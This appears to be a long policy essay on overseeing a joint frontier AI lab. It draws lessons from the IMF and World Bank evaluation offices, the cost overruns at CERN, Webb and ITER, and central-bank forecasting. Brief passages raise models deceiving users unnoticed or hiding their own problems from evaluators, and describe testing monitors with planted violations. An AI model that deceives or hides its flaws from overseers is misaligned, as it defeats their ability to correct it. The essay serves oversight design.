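Re-checking only a fifth of an auditor's test results can deter cheating. Suppose an audit contains 50 results and a second team repeats ten, chosen at random. If the auditor has falsified one result, there is a 20% chance that the team repeats it. If the auditor has falsified five, the chance that the team repeats at least one of them is 69%. Over four such audits, that chance rises to about 99%.

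AI tests are in one way easier to repeat than pollution readings, because a stored copy of a model does not change in ten days as a factory's emissions might. But two honest teams can get different scores if one is better at drawing out the model's abilities. The second team should therefore repeat some tests under the same conditions, to check the auditors' honesty, and run others in its own way, to check their skill. The council should be careful with bonuses for accuracy, because paying auditors for agreeing with the second team may discourage them from reporting a danger that only a very skilled tester would find.

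The supply of auditors may be the hardest constraint. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety testing of frontier AI, often in groups that specialise in one risk. Choosing an auditor at random from the list achieves little if only one group on it can test for biological dangers. In that case, the council could fund a second group, or at least have specialists from members' institutes repeat more of the first group's work.

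A large contract can also make a small auditor dependent on the lab. Financial auditing rules often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees as the point at which one client threatens its independence. An auditor that did all four audits for $4 million would need about $27 million in yearly fees to keep the lab's share at 15%. If the council divided the work equally among four auditors, each would need less than $7 million.

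## Setting up an evaluation office that reports to the council

An evaluation office is a permanent unit inside an organisation that judges the organisation's work and reports to the governing board, not to management. It can notice that the lab has made the same mistake in three successive training runs, or that the council ignored last year's warning about it. Outside auditors aren't required to track such patterns, because they examine one model and then leave.

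The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its members' economies and lends to those in trouble, created its evaluation office in 2001. The World Bank, which finances development projects, has had one since the 1970s. Both have boards of government representatives who decide on papers written by a much larger expert staff, so their experience is useful for a joint AI lab.

### How the two offices are built

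The *Terms of Reference* of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office contain most of the protections for its evaluators. The Executive Board, which represents the member governments, appoints the head for a single six-year term, which it can extend by at most one year. The head may not join the regular staff afterwards. The board may consult management about candidates, but according to the IMF, management takes no part in the choice. Because a second term and a staff job are both ruled out, the head has little to gain from pleasing anyone.

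The head has less protection from the board, which can end the appointment at any time without showing misconduct. This matters because the board approves every IMF loan, so an evaluation of a loan is partly an evaluation of the board. The Managing Director, who runs the staff, makes a similar point in the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Fourth External Evaluation* and concludes that the office must keep its distance from the board too.

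The head of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office chooses its staff, most of whom must come from outside the IMF, and proposes its budget to the board without going through management's budget process. In 2015 the office had 11 staff and 0.5% of the IMF's budget, while the World Bank's evaluators had 1.2% of the Bank's budget, according to the *Guide to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office* (2015) by the Bretton Woods Project, a watchdog.

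The IMF's *Evaluation Policy of the Independent Evaluation Office* (2025) requires staff to hand over any documents that evaluators ask for, except privileged legal advice, personal information about employees, and the top managers' confidential communications. If a department refuses, the chair of the board's evaluation committee mediates, and the board makes the final decision. Evaluators can also invite any employee to an interview without telling that person's manager, and the employee must accept.

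IMF management can comment on the evaluation office's draft reports but cannot change their conclusions. The office normally publishes its reports promptly, with management's comments. Only the board can prevent publication, and only in exceptional circumstances. The Managing Director responds to each recommendation before the board decides which ones to endorse. Management then has six months to present an implementation plan, and the internal auditors report on progress once a year.

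The head of the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group also reports directly to the board. A board committee oversees the head's selection and removal and reviews the office's work programme and budget. In 2015 the World Bank's *IEG External Review Report*, written by outside reviewers, recommended limiting the head to a single five-year term with no move into a Bank job, much like the IMF's rules.

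### How the World Bank's evaluators re-rate projects

When a World Bank project ends, the staff responsible for it write a completion report and rate the outcome on a six-point scale, from highly unsatisfactory to highly satisfactory. The Bank's evaluators check whether the evidence in the report supports the rating and then give their own. They also visit a minority of projects to reassess them on site. According to *World Bank Group Evaluation Profile* (2016), they also routinely judge the quality of the staff's self-evaluations.

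Suppose staff rate 85 out of 100 projects moderately satisfactory or better. The evaluators move 12 of these below that threshold and two others above it, which leaves 75. The Bank calls the ten-point difference the "disconnect". The actual gap has varied by year and depends on which staff ratings one uses, but it was very roughly ten points in the 2010s. Staff were more optimistic than the evaluators, although the two sides agreed on most projects.

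A council could learn a lot about the staff's bias from such a gap. Crawford and Sobel's model assumes the council knows this bias, but several years of paired ratings are one of the few ways to measure it.

The method has two weaknesses. The evaluators mostly start from the staff's own report, so if the staff leave out a failure, both ratings may be too high. Staff may also put their effort into defending the rating. The World Bank's evaluators found in *Behind the Mirror* (2016) that the Bank's staff tended to treat self-evaluation as a matter of compliance, and that attention to ratings got in the way of learning.

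### What the IMF's evaluators found

In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), the office asked why the IMF gave so little warning of the 2008 crisis. From 2004 to 2007 the IMF's main message was optimistic, and its staff praised the light regulation and financial innovation that later proved damaging. The evaluators blamed groupthink and intellectual capture, among other causes. Staff shared one way of looking at the economy and deferred to the authorities of the largest rich countries, where they thought a major crisis unlikely. Departments did not combine their findings, and economists saw little reward for disagreeing. Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned publicly in 2005 that financial innovation had made the system riskier, but his warning had little effect on the IMF's work.

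The evaluators saw the pattern by comparing four years of papers and interviewing the people who wrote them. An auditor checking one country report at a time could easily have missed it, because each report might have followed the rules.

It is hard to say how much the 2011 report changed. The IMF began examining large financial sectors more strictly and made regular stability assessments compulsory for 25 of them. But its board made that decision in September 2010, before the report came out, and the crisis alone was enough reason to make it.

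The office had already criticised the board in its 2008 report on the IMF's governance. Directors, it found, spent too much time on day-to-day business and too little on supervision, and had no proper way of holding management to account. The board discussed the report on 21 May 2008, and by 31 July a working group of directors had produced a first response (IMF, 2008). Yet *Recurring Issues from a Decade of Evaluation* (IMF Independent Evaluation Office, 2014) still covered board oversight.

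The latest evaluation, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Climate Change* (2026), covers the IMF's climate work from 2021 to mid-2025. Member governments valued the work, but the office found that during the launch, weak coordination let projects multiply, early spending exceeded the budget, and many staff felt rushed into subjects they did not know well enough. A lab that suddenly adds biological testing could easily have the same problems.

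The board supported all three main recommendations (the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IEO Releases Evaluation of The IMF and Climate Change*, 2026). Management supported them "with some qualifications" and promised a plan that fits its resources, according to the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director* (2026). It is too early to know the results.

### What happened to the recommendations

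Outside panels have reviewed the IMF's evaluation office four times, and each raised the problem of weak follow-up. *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability* (García-Silva, Sembene and Jin, 2024), the fourth panel's report, summarises the earlier reviews. In 2006 the first panel asked for more systematic tracking. In 2013 the second found that the board took too little responsibility for follow-up and that management had a conflict of interest. In 2018 the third concluded that the office had limited impact and that evaluation was becoming routine. The fourth panel still found the process too bureaucratic.

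The most recent figures are better. The IMF's *Fifteenth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2025) covers 48 promised actions. Staff had completed 24 of them within the year, and 16 of the rest were overdue. This 50% completion rate was well above the 35% average over the previous seven reports. At 35% a year, 27 out of 100 promised actions would still be open after three years, by which time the example lab would have carried out 12 training runs.

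A completed action may not have solved the problem, and the auditors do not assess whether it did. One action they closed introduced a measure of how long staff work on the same country. Directors broadly shared the evaluators' concern that this might not be enough to give countries continuity and tailored advice.

The board's own procedures also favour management. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the IMF counts a director who does not comment on a recommendation as supporting management's position. If a council with nine equal votes used this rule, a recommendation that management opposed would fail by six to three when three delegates spoke for it, one spoke against it and five said nothing.

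Boards do seem to act on some of their evaluations. The internal auditors took over the tracking in 2014, the year after the second panel had objected to management's role. The IMF's *Terms of Reference for the Fourth External Evaluation* (2023) credits the first three panels with many changes to the office's policies and to follow-up. A slow response can also be the right one. García-Silva and colleagues note that boards may overestimate the benefits of a recommendation when they endorse it and underestimate the cost. Endorsing everything is easy when the costs come later, so a board that occasionally rejects a recommendation and gives reasons may be taking its evaluators more seriously than one that endorses them all.

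### Late reports, reluctant staff and former insiders

The IMF office's evaluations have taken about 23 months on average over the past decade. The main reports averaged 28,000 words and came with nine background papers. At four training runs a year, the example lab would start seven more runs before such a report was ready.

The IMF's rules add to the delay because evaluators are supposed to avoid interfering with current operations. Even the climate evaluation, which counts as early-stage, came out almost five years after the board adopted the climate strategy. To follow the rule, the evaluators left out arrangements under the IMF's new climate lending facility that had not ended before July 2025.

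A late report can still be useful if the organisation is about to repeat its mistake, especially if the report is well timed. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office published its evaluation of the IMF's advice on taxes and spending in December 2025 (*IEO Releases Evaluation of the IMF Advice on Fiscal Policy*, 2025). The evaluation was meant to inform a wider review of how the IMF monitors economies, according to Bretton Woods Project's *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* (2026). The board completed that review nine months later, on 17 September 2026 (McIntire, *Memo to Silvana Tenreyro*, 2026).

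Evaluators can also start sooner. García-Silva and colleagues praise the office's evaluation of the IMF's response to Covid-19, which it carried out while the pandemic was still affecting economies. They add that the World Bank's evaluators can examine programmes still under way. Most IMF directors supported the idea of early-stage evaluations (the IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up*, 2024). The office now aims to finish each evaluation in about 18 months, or 12 for narrower topics.

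Even with a right to documents, an evaluator depends on the staff to learn which documents exist. The IMF's evaluators should make their requests as specific as possible, which is hard when they do not know that a document exists. The duty to accept interviews helps, because an employee can mention a file that nobody thought to request. In the fourth panel's survey, 21% of staff respondents called the evaluators' requests unduly burdensome and 10% called them excessively intrusive, though only 158 people replied. Earlier panels had heard that staff were reluctant to provide information, but the fourth panel heard no such complaints about 2019 to 2023.

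Critics can also point out that many evaluators are insiders. Pablo Moreno was a sitting member of the IMF's board when it chose him to head its evaluation office (Bretton Woods Project, *IMF's Independent Evaluation Office appoints new director and releases 2023 work plan*, 2022). Alison Evans had earlier spent six years as an economist at the World Bank, which appointed her to direct its evaluation group in 2018 (Bretton Woods Project, *World Bank appoints Independent Evaluation Group Director and Inspection Panel member*, 2019). IMF staff who join the evaluation office can return to their old department within six years, so they may have to work for someone they criticised.

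But insiders know where the problems are likely to be, and an office without any would be easier to mislead. Reviewers disagree about when evaluators should be allowed to take jobs at the institution they evaluate. The World Bank's 2015 reviewers wanted to permanently bar the head of its evaluation office from Bank jobs, while García-Silva and colleagues saw little sense in the waiting periods that the IMF imposes on some evaluators before they can join its staff. Only 10% of the IMF staff they surveyed thought that working in the evaluation office would help their career, so the bigger difficulty may be persuading good people to join at all.

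### An office for the example lab

An office of 15 people would be 1% of the example lab's workforce. It would judge the council's conduct as well as the staff's work.

| Subject | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Head | One five-year term. Six of nine governments must agree to appoint or dismiss the head, and must publish their reasons for a dismissal | Any four governments can protect a head who criticises the others |
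| Later jobs | The head may never work for the lab or its main contractors | The head has no future employer to please |
| Budget | Fixed for five years, outside management's control, and only a two-thirds vote can cut it | An unwelcome report cannot cost the office next year's money |
| Staff | At most five of the 15 on loan from the lab, and none of them evaluates the team they will return to | The office needs inside knowledge, but outsiders should be in the majority |
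| Publication | All nine governments get the full report on the same day, and the public gets a version within 30 days | Only the council can remove passages for security reasons |
| Reply | The lab's director answers each recommendation within two weeks, and the council votes at its next meeting | A six-month wait would cover two training runs |
| Silence | A delegate who says nothing counts as supporting the evaluators | In the example above, the recommendation would pass by eight to one |

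Under the rule on silence, a poor recommendation could pass without anyone having read it carefully. The office should therefore make no more than three recommendations per report and estimate what each would cost.

Evaluators should be free to watch any work in progress, but they may not give orders to the people doing it. That limit would be enough, and it is narrower than the IMF's rule against interfering with current work. The lab should not copy the IMF's rule, because if evaluators waited until work on a model was finished, the staff would already have replaced it.

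Twelve of the office's 15 staff could work in four teams of three, each following one training run from start to finish. A week before the council votes on using the model inside the lab, the team would send all delegates a note of at most five pages stating whether the lab's staff had kept to the agreed testing plan and which questions remained open. The final report would follow within six weeks of the model's first use, early enough to affect the next run. The head and the other two would follow up on old recommendations and carry out one longer study a year, for example on whether the lab staff's assumptions have become too uniform.

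Evaluators who comment during a training run may later have to judge their own advice, so a different team should write the final report. Every year, each team would follow one run and review another. Swapping teams also makes evaluators less likely to adopt the outlook of engineers they have worked beside for months.

The office's staff also need a standing right to read the training logs, the incident reports and the results of every test, including tests that engineers abandoned or repeated, without having to request them. Evaluators who can browse the test records might come across problems they might not have known to ask about, such as the early version that gave advice on growing a pathogen. Management should not be able to see which records the evaluators open. To limit leaks, the evaluators can read the files on the lab's own secure machines.

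Fifteen people can't read everything a frontier lab records. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office already uses language models to analyse and classify information from staff reports, and the lab's evaluators would have to do something similar on a larger scale. They should use another developer's model, since the lab's own model might miss or hide problems with itself, and they should also check a random sample of the records by hand.

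The World Bank's ratings could work here if staff and evaluators rated individual claims instead of whole models. With only four models a year, a single changed rating would move the gap between staff and evaluators by 25 percentage points. Suppose each paper for a deployment vote contains ten important claims, such as "the safeguards block requests for help with weapons". Staff say in advance how well the evidence supports each claim, and evaluators give their own ratings afterwards. If staff call 36 of the year's 40 claims well supported and evaluators accept only 30, the gap is 15 points. The delegates would also know which kinds of claim to doubt.

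The office should decide when the lab has carried out a recommendation, and should test whether the remedy works. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *MAR 2024* (2024) reports that managers at the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, often rate their own follow-up more favourably than the evaluators do. The lab should attach a list of overdue recommendations to every request for a new training run. Any four governments could then refuse the run until the staff had dealt with the most serious ones, which would give the lab a stronger incentive to act than an annual report on delays.

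## Scheduling reviews that find trouble early

An evaluation office can tell the council that a run is going badly, but it cannot stop the work. To stop it, the council needs review points, stages that the lab may not pass until outsiders have examined its work so far. Governments have paid for large scientific machines for decades, and their experience shows how late they can learn about trouble without good review points.

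### CERN's missing 850 million francs

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a council much like the example lab's. Delegates of its member states (20 in 2001) decide on its programme and budget. In December 1996 they agreed to build the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring in which protons collide, in a single stage by 2005. *CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now—and Pay for It Later* (Physics Today, 1997) reported that they cut the member states' contributions at the same meeting. The budget of 2.6 billion Swiss francs contained no reserve for unexpected costs.

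For years the delegates heard good news. In December 2000 the director-general, Maiani (2000), in *CERN in the year 2000*, told them that orders were going out on schedule and within budget. Another of his 55 slides mentioned possible extra costs of less than 20%, but did not make clear which parts of the project it meant. At a meeting in June 2001 he announced that the first collisions were 1,754 days away. CERN's press release about the meeting, *1754 Days to the LHC and counting!* (2001), mentions no cost problem.

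Three months later, management revealed that the LHC would cost 850 million francs more than planned, an increase of about a third. According to Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001), the extra costs included 150 million for unplanned magnet prototypes, 180 million for assembling magnets and 120 million for computing. Only 480 million was for items in the original LHC budget, an overrun of about 18%. CERN's general budget was supposed to absorb the rest. The December slide may have been correct by one way of counting, but it did not prepare the delegates for the total. The British delegate, Ian Halliday, asked how management could have got into this without warning them.

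The council froze 5% of CERN's annual budget and set up an external committee under Robert Aymar, who was then running the fusion project ITER. The committee worked for five months and listened to staff who approached it unofficially. It found the design excellent but saw "serious weaknesses" in cost control, contract management and financial reporting, according to CERN (2002).

Aymar traced the trouble to 1996. In CERN Bulletin's *A view from outside*, he said that staff had wanted the physics and technology to be as perfect as possible and had paid little attention to cost, while management had not given the LHC priority over other experiments. His interim report also blamed the budget cut and the lack of realistic planning for its consequences (Physics Today's *CERN Outlines Plan to Pay for LHC*, 2002). The governments had therefore helped cause a problem they didn't hear about for almost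 five years.

They accepted the committee's recommendations. CERN moved 500 million francs to the LHC from other work, postponed the start to 2007 and stretched the payments to 2010. It also began comparing money spent with work completed, a method called earned value. Maiani (2002), in *Changing the culture of big science*, admitted that CERN had not realised a project this large needed new monitoring systems. The first protons circulated in September 2008.

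### Seven red ratings for the Webb telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope had a fixed review point, the Confirmation Review of July 2008, at which NASA's senior managers approved its budget and schedule. They thought they had a 70% chance of launching it in June 2014 for nearly $5 billion in total.

Two years later, an independent panel under the engineer John Casani concluded that the project had never had a chance of meeting that plan. According to NASA's *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (ICRP) Final Report* (2010), the project's managers had not recalculated the cost item by item and had left out problems they already knew about. NASA's own independent estimators had estimated the cost at $500 million more than the figure senior managers approved. The outside board advising on the decision was free to use or ignore that estimate, and it recommended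 the lower figure.

The project then rated its own cost performance "red", the worst rating, in seven of the next nine quarters. NASA's leaders thought the contractor was failing to control its costs, and they added money a little at a time. The project stayed within each year's budget by postponing work, which typically made that work two or three times as expensive. The panel described the oversight as "over reporting and under reviewing", because managers at several levels received monthly and quarterly reports but none had analysts to check the figures.

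NASA set up the panel only because Senator Barbara Mikulski had demanded an independent review. It then reorganised the project and put a new senior manager in charge, according to a statement by its administrator in SpaceNews. In 2011 it chose October 2018 as the new launch date.

That plan failed too. In February 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, doubted that the telescope would meet its latest launch date, in 2019. A month later NASA announced a further delay and appointed another review board (Physics World, *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope delayed yet again to 2021*). In a report that NASA (2018) published with its reply, the board found that the project had completed only about half of its scheduled tasks on time over the previous nine months. Workers had also made small mistakes with large consequences. One inspector had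 taken a technician's word that some wiring was correct, and the wiring then sent too much voltage through the equipment.

The board compared reports from different levels and found that the monthly reports agreed with one another, but the summaries for more senior managers could be read as playing down the trouble. Some summaries used yellow to mean a minor issue, whereas at NASA it normally means that a known problem may compromise the project. The board recommended a launch in March 2021, 29 months later than the 2011 plan. At $34.7 million a month, the delay would cost about $1 billion.

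NASA accepted the intent of every recommendation. The telescope launched in December 2021, which according to GAO was 90 months later than originally planned. It has worked very well since, but overseers can be misled about a project's cost for a decade even when the project produces excellent science.

### ITER's reviews every two years

ITER is a fusion reactor that seven members, including the EU, the United States and China, are building in southern France. Its founding agreement requires an independent review of management every two years, even if there is no crisis.

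The 2013 review warned that "the project is in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*. The review made 11 recommendations, including a realistic schedule, fewer senior managers and a new director-general. When the ITER Council received the review, it issued a much calmer press release, noting that construction was progressing and promising a plan of action (ITER, 2013). The public learned how harsh the review was when the New Yorker published a leaked summary.

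The trouble predated the review. A later GAO report found that the cost to the United States had grown substantially since 2006, and that the international schedule was too unreliable to base the American budget on. The council unanimously approved reforms in February 2014 (ITER, 2014). It appointed a new director-general in March 2015 (Fusion for Energy, *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*), 16 months after receiving the review.

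Under the new leadership, the members agreed in 2016 to first test the machine in December 2025 and to use full fusion fuel in 2035. In 2024 ITER's management proposed starting research in 2034 and using full fusion fuel in 2039, at an extra cost of about €5 billion. Engineers are still assembling the reactor in 2026. The pandemic and repairs to faulty components explain some of the delay. Governments could learn from the biennial reviews that the organisation was badly run, but could not rely on them to find every defective part.

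ITER also had a review point that could stop work. The project needed the French nuclear regulator's permission to weld the sections of the reactor vessel together. In early 2022 the regulator refused, partly because the first sections were not exactly the right shape, which would have been much harder to correct after welding.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

The United States began building a collider in Texas larger than the LHC, then cancelled it. In 1986 Department of Energy reviewers accepted the designers' estimate of about $3 billion, which left out inflation and the particle detectors. The official estimate rose to $4.4 billion in 1987 and $8.25 billion in 1991, partly because the designers changed the magnets. In February 1993 GAO reported that the project was over budget and behind schedule, and that the laboratory still had no fully working system for tracking cost and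 progress. The department was still defending the 1991 figure, but by then estimates of the final cost were passing $10 billion. Congress ended the project that October, after about $2 billion had been spent.

The cancellation worried physicists for years. When the LHC's overrun came out in 2001, the CERN Council's vice-president felt the need to say that CERN was not in the same situation.

### Why bad news travels slowly

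All four projects began with an optimistic plan. A low estimate makes approval more likely, and the people who would have to find more money have little reason to question it. An optimistic plan also makes later reports less informative. A project that cannot meet its budget will be rated red every quarter, so managers get used to red and can no longer tell an ordinary problem from a hopeless one.

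Bad news also becomes milder as it moves up. Suppose an engineer at the example lab thinks there is a 50% chance that an important safeguard will fail. Four people pass the warning on, and each makes the risk sound a fifth smaller, perhaps only by choosing a gentler word. The council then hears that the risk is about 20%, though nobody has told an outright lie. The Webb board's remedy was to use the same charts and ratings at every level. A joint lab could go further by attaching the engineer's original warning to the director's summary.

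The evidence here is mixed on whether reviewers chosen by management are too lenient. NASA convened both Webb panels, and both were blunt. CERN's management proposed the Aymar review, which blamed management, although the review committee reported to the council. Perhaps managers choose tougher reviewers once a crisis is public, because only a tough review will restore trust. The greater danger may be that management decides when to call a review. Reviewers can also have interests of their own. CERN's council later appointed Aymar to Maiani's job. Nothing suggests that he had this in mind during the review, but a joint lab could bar reviewers in advance from taking the jobs of managers they review.

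Overseers sometimes prefer not to know about problems. NASA officials knew that the Webb project was postponing work and tacitly accepted it, because the alternative was taking money from other telescopes. A council whose members have promised their parliaments a model by a certain date would be tempted to do the same.

### Do reviews at fixed stages work?

The US Department of Energy reviews its large science projects at set stages, such as before it approves a budget and before construction starts, and at regular intervals in between. The reviewers include specialists from other laboratories, who spend a few days questioning the staff. Physicists call these "Lehman reviews" after Daniel Lehman, who ran them for many years.

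One of these reviews took place in June 2002, the month CERN's council received the Aymar report. Over two days, Lehman and seven others examined the American contribution to the LHC accelerator. They found the work 75% complete when it should have been 81% complete, according to the Department of Energy/National Science Foundation's *Mini-Review Report on the U.S. LHC Accelerator Project* (2002). Such a figure is useful because it shows a lag while there is still time to respond. The committee was not fully independent, because some of its members managed the project for the government, though three came from other laboratories.

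The United States finished its $531 million share of the LHC on budget and ahead of schedule, as the Department of Energy's *U.S. Contribution to World's Most Powerful Particle Accelerator Completed* (2008) announced. But this record can't be fairly compared with CERN's, because the Americans had to deliver a defined set of components, while CERN had to dig the caverns, put everything together and cover shortfalls in other countries' contributions. The Super Collider also went through the department's reviews and was still cancelled.

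In 2009 GAO removed the Office of Science, which runs these reviews, from its list of federal programmes at high risk of mismanagement, but kept the department's nuclear weapons and waste projects on it. This is some further evidence that the reviews work, but not proof, because the Office of Science also had other advantages. Many practitioners also believe in such reviews. A European Commission (2018) expert group recommended preparing and approving large research facilities in standard phases, and CERN now holds repeated cost and schedule reviews of its LHC upgrade (CERN, 2016).

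Webb's Confirmation Review shows why fixed dates alone are not enough. It came at the right time, before the most expensive work, and a better estimate already existed. The review failed because nobody had to explain why the approved budget was $500 million below that estimate. Before a council votes, it should therefore require the staff to explain any difference between their estimate and an independent one.

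### What changes for a training run

A collider takes decades to build, but a training run may finish before the next quarterly report. The timing of the lab's reviews should therefore depend on the work's progress rather than the calendar.

An AI lab can also have problems that none of its employees know about. When a project overspends, somebody usually has the invoices, and a reviewer who asks the right person can find them. But a model may have learned to deceive its users without anyone at the lab noticing. Interviews cannot reveal that, so reviewers need test results as well as documents, and even those may miss it.

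Training a model is in one respect easier to review than building a telescope. A half-built telescope is useless, which made it hard for NASA to stop. Staff who train a model save copies of the weights as they go, so they can pause, test a copy and resume from the same place. Stopping is therefore less final, and the decision to stop should be easier to make.

### Four review points for the example lab

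The council's secretariat, not the lab's management, should choose a panel of two of its own specialists and three outside scientists for each run. The limits in the last column are examples for the council to adjust.

| Review point | What the panel asks | Who else supplies evidence | What stops the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the run starts | What do staff expect the model to be able to do? Which tests will they run, and when? | A second team that estimates the risks separately | No agreed testing plan, or an unexplained difference between the two estimates |
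| At half the planned computation or the end of pre-training, whichever comes first | Is the model developing as expected? What have staff changed since the start? | Auditors, who test a saved copy | A dangerous ability above the council's limit, or a safeguard that staff have switched off |
| Ten days before use inside the lab | What could the model do with the access it will get? Would anyone notice if it misbehaved? | Auditors, and the evaluation team that followed the run | Monitoring that misses more than five of 100 planted violations |
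| Three weeks before release | What went wrong during internal use? Can outsiders get round the safeguards? | Outside testers, and the incident records | A serious incident without a known cause, or safeguards that testers defeat within five working days |

A planted violation is a forbidden action that auditors stage to see whether the monitoring system catches it. The number planted affects how often a weak system passes. A system that catches only 90% of violations would pass the test in the table about 6% of the time, but it would pass 39% of the time if the auditors planted only 20 violations and allowed one miss.

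Before the part-way review, staff should give the saved copy a short round of post-training so that the auditors can test it properly. A good result at this point is evidence about the model's abilities, but it is little evidence about how the finished model will behave, because the full post-training is still to come.

The example council votes on starting a run and on deployment, but not on continuing a run. It can still let the part-way review halt a run by approving only the first half of the computation at the start. If the panel finds none of the agreed reasons to stop, the second half goes ahead without a vote. If it finds one, staff need six governments to agree before they continue. If stopping the run required six votes instead, the run might end before the council could meet.

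Pausing a run for the part-way review would cost the lab €1.44 million if 10,000 processors stood idle for three days at €2 an hour each. Staff could instead keep training during the review and discard the three days' work if the panel stops the run. If that happened once in 20 reviews, the average loss would be €72,000 per review. Staff should pause straight away, though, if a saved copy has crossed a danger limit or if the model in training can reach the internet.

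The reviews need not take much labour. Four runs a year with four reviews each make 16 reviews. If five people spend three days on each, the total is 240 working days, about one full-time employee's working year, plus the time to read and write. As with auditors, finding enough independent people may be harder than paying them.

Staff who know the date of a review may hold back a worrying result until the panel has left, or spend the week before on slides instead of on the model. The notification deadlines therefore have to apply between reviews as well. The panel should also choose whom it interviews and promise not to attribute what interviewees say. The 2018 Webb board did this with people at several levels of the project and called the interviews invaluable.

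Like the evaluators, the panel can become too familiar with the lab, so the secretariat could replace one outside scientist after each run. If 16 reviews a year never stop or change a run, the limits may be too loose. An auditor can check by applying the limits to an old model that the lab knows to be unsafe.

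## Using staff forecasts without being governed by them

At the first review of a training run, the council has little to rely on except the staff's forecast. Committees that set interest rates have relied on their staff's inflation forecasts for decades, because a rate change can take a year or more to have its full effect on prices.

### How a central bank makes its forecast

In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), describes a process that takes five or six weeks and repeats every quarter.

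The staff update last quarter's forecast with new data. They use statistical models for the current quarter and the next. For the rest of the three-year forecast, they combine the results of many models inside a central one called COMPASS, a set of equations describing how households and firms behave.

The staff then adjust the results where they think the models are wrong, and the nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee make their own adjustments. For example, members came to believe that high inflation was pushing up wages by more, and for longer, than the models implied, so they changed the forecasts for inflation and wages.

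The forecast also rests on assumptions that the committee mostly does not choose. It assumes that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, that energy prices will follow the futures markets, and that the government will keep to its announced taxes and spending. If markets expect three rate cuts and the members intend to make none, the published forecast will show higher inflation than the members expect.

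The Bank of England's committee approves the forecast as its own. At the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank, staff produce the forecast with little or no input from the people who vote on policy. Federal Reserve staff circulate their forecast before each meeting, along with the policy alternatives they have drafted, and the public sees the forecast only five years later.

### Whether policymakers improve on their staff

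The Federal Reserve's policymakers and staff forecast separately, so outsiders can compare their forecasts. Christina and David Romer did this for 1979 to 2001 in *The FOMC versus the Staff* (2008). Twice a year, members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, forecast inflation, growth and unemployment with access to the staff's figures. The Romers paired the midpoint of the members' range with the staff forecast from the same time and calculated which weighted combination of the two would have best predicted what happened.

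For inflation and unemployment, the best combination of the two forecasts gave the staff's a weight of about one and the committee's a weight of about zero. If the staff forecast 3% inflation and the committee 4%, the best guess was about 3%. The results for growth were less clear. Gaps between the two forecasts also helped to predict unusual changes in interest rates, so the committee members may have been acting on information that was useless or even harmful.

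This result rests on fewer than 50 pairs of forecasts, and Christina Romer called it a first pass at the topic in an interview with the Minneapolis Fed. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that policymakers did improve on the staff forecasts in more recent years, especially when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. That might favour the delegates, since conditions in frontier AI are nearly always uncertain, but a diplomat with twelve votes a year to prepare for probably has less to add than an FOMC member. Many FOMC members are economists, and the presidents of the regional reserve banks have their own research departments.

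*A Defense of the FOMC* (Ellison and Sargent, 2012) argues that the committee's forecasts may be worst cases rather than best guesses. Suppose the staff's model predicts 2% inflation, but the committee suspects that the model is wrong in some way it cannot identify. If the worst plausible error would mean 4% inflation, a cautious committee may choose an interest rate that works tolerably well even then, and report 4% as its forecast. That forecast will usually be wrong, but the decision behind it may be sensible. Ellison and Sargent use a simple model of the economy to show that such behaviour could produce the pattern the Romers found. This doesn't establish that the members were thinking this way, and the Federal Reserve did not label the figures as worst cases.

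A council can avoid the ambiguity by keeping its forecast separate from its tolerance for risk. Suppose the lab's staff estimate a 5% chance that a new model could help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, and several delegates find that alarming. Unless they have evidence for a higher figure, they should accept the 5% and vote against any run with a risk above 2%, rather than raise the estimate to 20%. The governments can then argue openly about how much risk to accept, which is their job, and somebody can later check whether 5% was right. Delegates who think the staff are wrong should record their own estimate and their reasons.

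### What the Bank of England changed

Bernanke's review followed a very bad period for forecasters. The Bank's typical error in forecasting inflation a year ahead rose from 0.64 percentage points in 2015–19 to 4.6 points between the second quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2023. Other central banks did about as badly in the later period, with typical errors of 4.99 points at the European Central Bank and 3.07 at the Bank of Canada. Bernanke therefore blamed most of the error on events that hardly anyone foresaw, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

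He was much more critical of how the Bank produced its forecasts. Staff worked with outdated software and often moved results from one model to another by hand, which left them little time to test alternatives or find out why earlier forecasts had failed. In COMPASS, people's long-run inflation expectations always stayed at 2%, so inflation in the model tended to return to the target. Staff also started each forecast from the previous one, and adjustments accumulated from quarter to quarter. A committee that discusses only what has changed since the last forecast can easily miss an error in the starting point.

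Bernanke made twelve recommendations. He wanted the staff to investigate large errors regularly and to give the committee alternative scenarios as well as the central forecast. He also wanted the Bank to drop its fan charts, which show the uncertainty around a forecast as a widening band. The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve.

By the end of 2026, the Bank of England's published forecast no longer represented the Monetary Policy Committee's "best collective judgement". It is now a projection, based on a staff proposal, that a majority of members consider a reasonable baseline. Members no longer have to negotiate until one set of numbers suits everybody, because they can explain their own views in the minutes, as *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) describes. The Bank has kept the fan charts for now, but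 bases them only on past forecast errors. It has also kept its forecasting model, COMPASS, and improved how the model treats energy.

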